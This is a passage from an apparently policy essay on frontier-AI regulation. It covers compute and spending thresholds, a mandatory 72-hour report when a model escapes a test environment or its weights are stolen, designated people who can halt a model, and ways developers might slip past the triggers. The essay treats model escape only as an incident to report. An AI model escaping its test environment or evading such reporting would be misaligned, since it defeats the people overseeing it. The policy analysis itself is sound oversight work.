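| Set a default | The threshold falls to a third of its level in any year when the regulator does not set a new one, but never below 10^25 FLOP | More ordinary models above the line |
| Cover early danger | The first notice comes before training. Developers report stolen weights or an escape from a test environment within 72 hours, even without harm | More confidential information to protect |
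| Be cautious about gaps | A developer that withholds its compute records or test results must take extra precautions until it supplies them | Extra work for developers with poor records |
| Prepare the response | Each notice names someone who can halt the model, and developers and cloud companies agree on emergency plans | Staff and regular exercises |

The new version would cover several cases the original missed. A rich company that used distillation to stay below 10^26 FLOP would still have to report because of its spending. A developer whose model escaped during training would have to report the escape within three days, even if it never finished or released the model. Most developers would file only a short notice, and a full review would follow only if a capability test or incident raised concerns.

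The automatic default could still be too slow. If the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold in a year, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25. The threshold would have fallen only to 3.3 × 10^25, so a small developer could train the model without crossing it. The capability test would then have to catch that model, but a developer abroad might refuse testing and publish the weights anyway.

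One false set of records could also defeat all three triggers if the regulator gets its compute, spending and test figures from the developer. The law should therefore require at least one source that the developer doesn't control, such as chip-hours reported by cloud companies. That still wouldn't cover a developer that trained on its own hidden chips. Outside auditors could help, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire them.

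The regulator might also lack the staff to read the notices or give an order in time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the July bill. A default can change a number without staff, but the regulator would still need staff to investigate an escaped model.

Finally, lawmakers may remove the parts that make the law work. Before SB 53 passed, they dropped its independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for its heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. These changes helped answer opponents' objections, so a version with all six rules might have protected people better but been less likely to pass.
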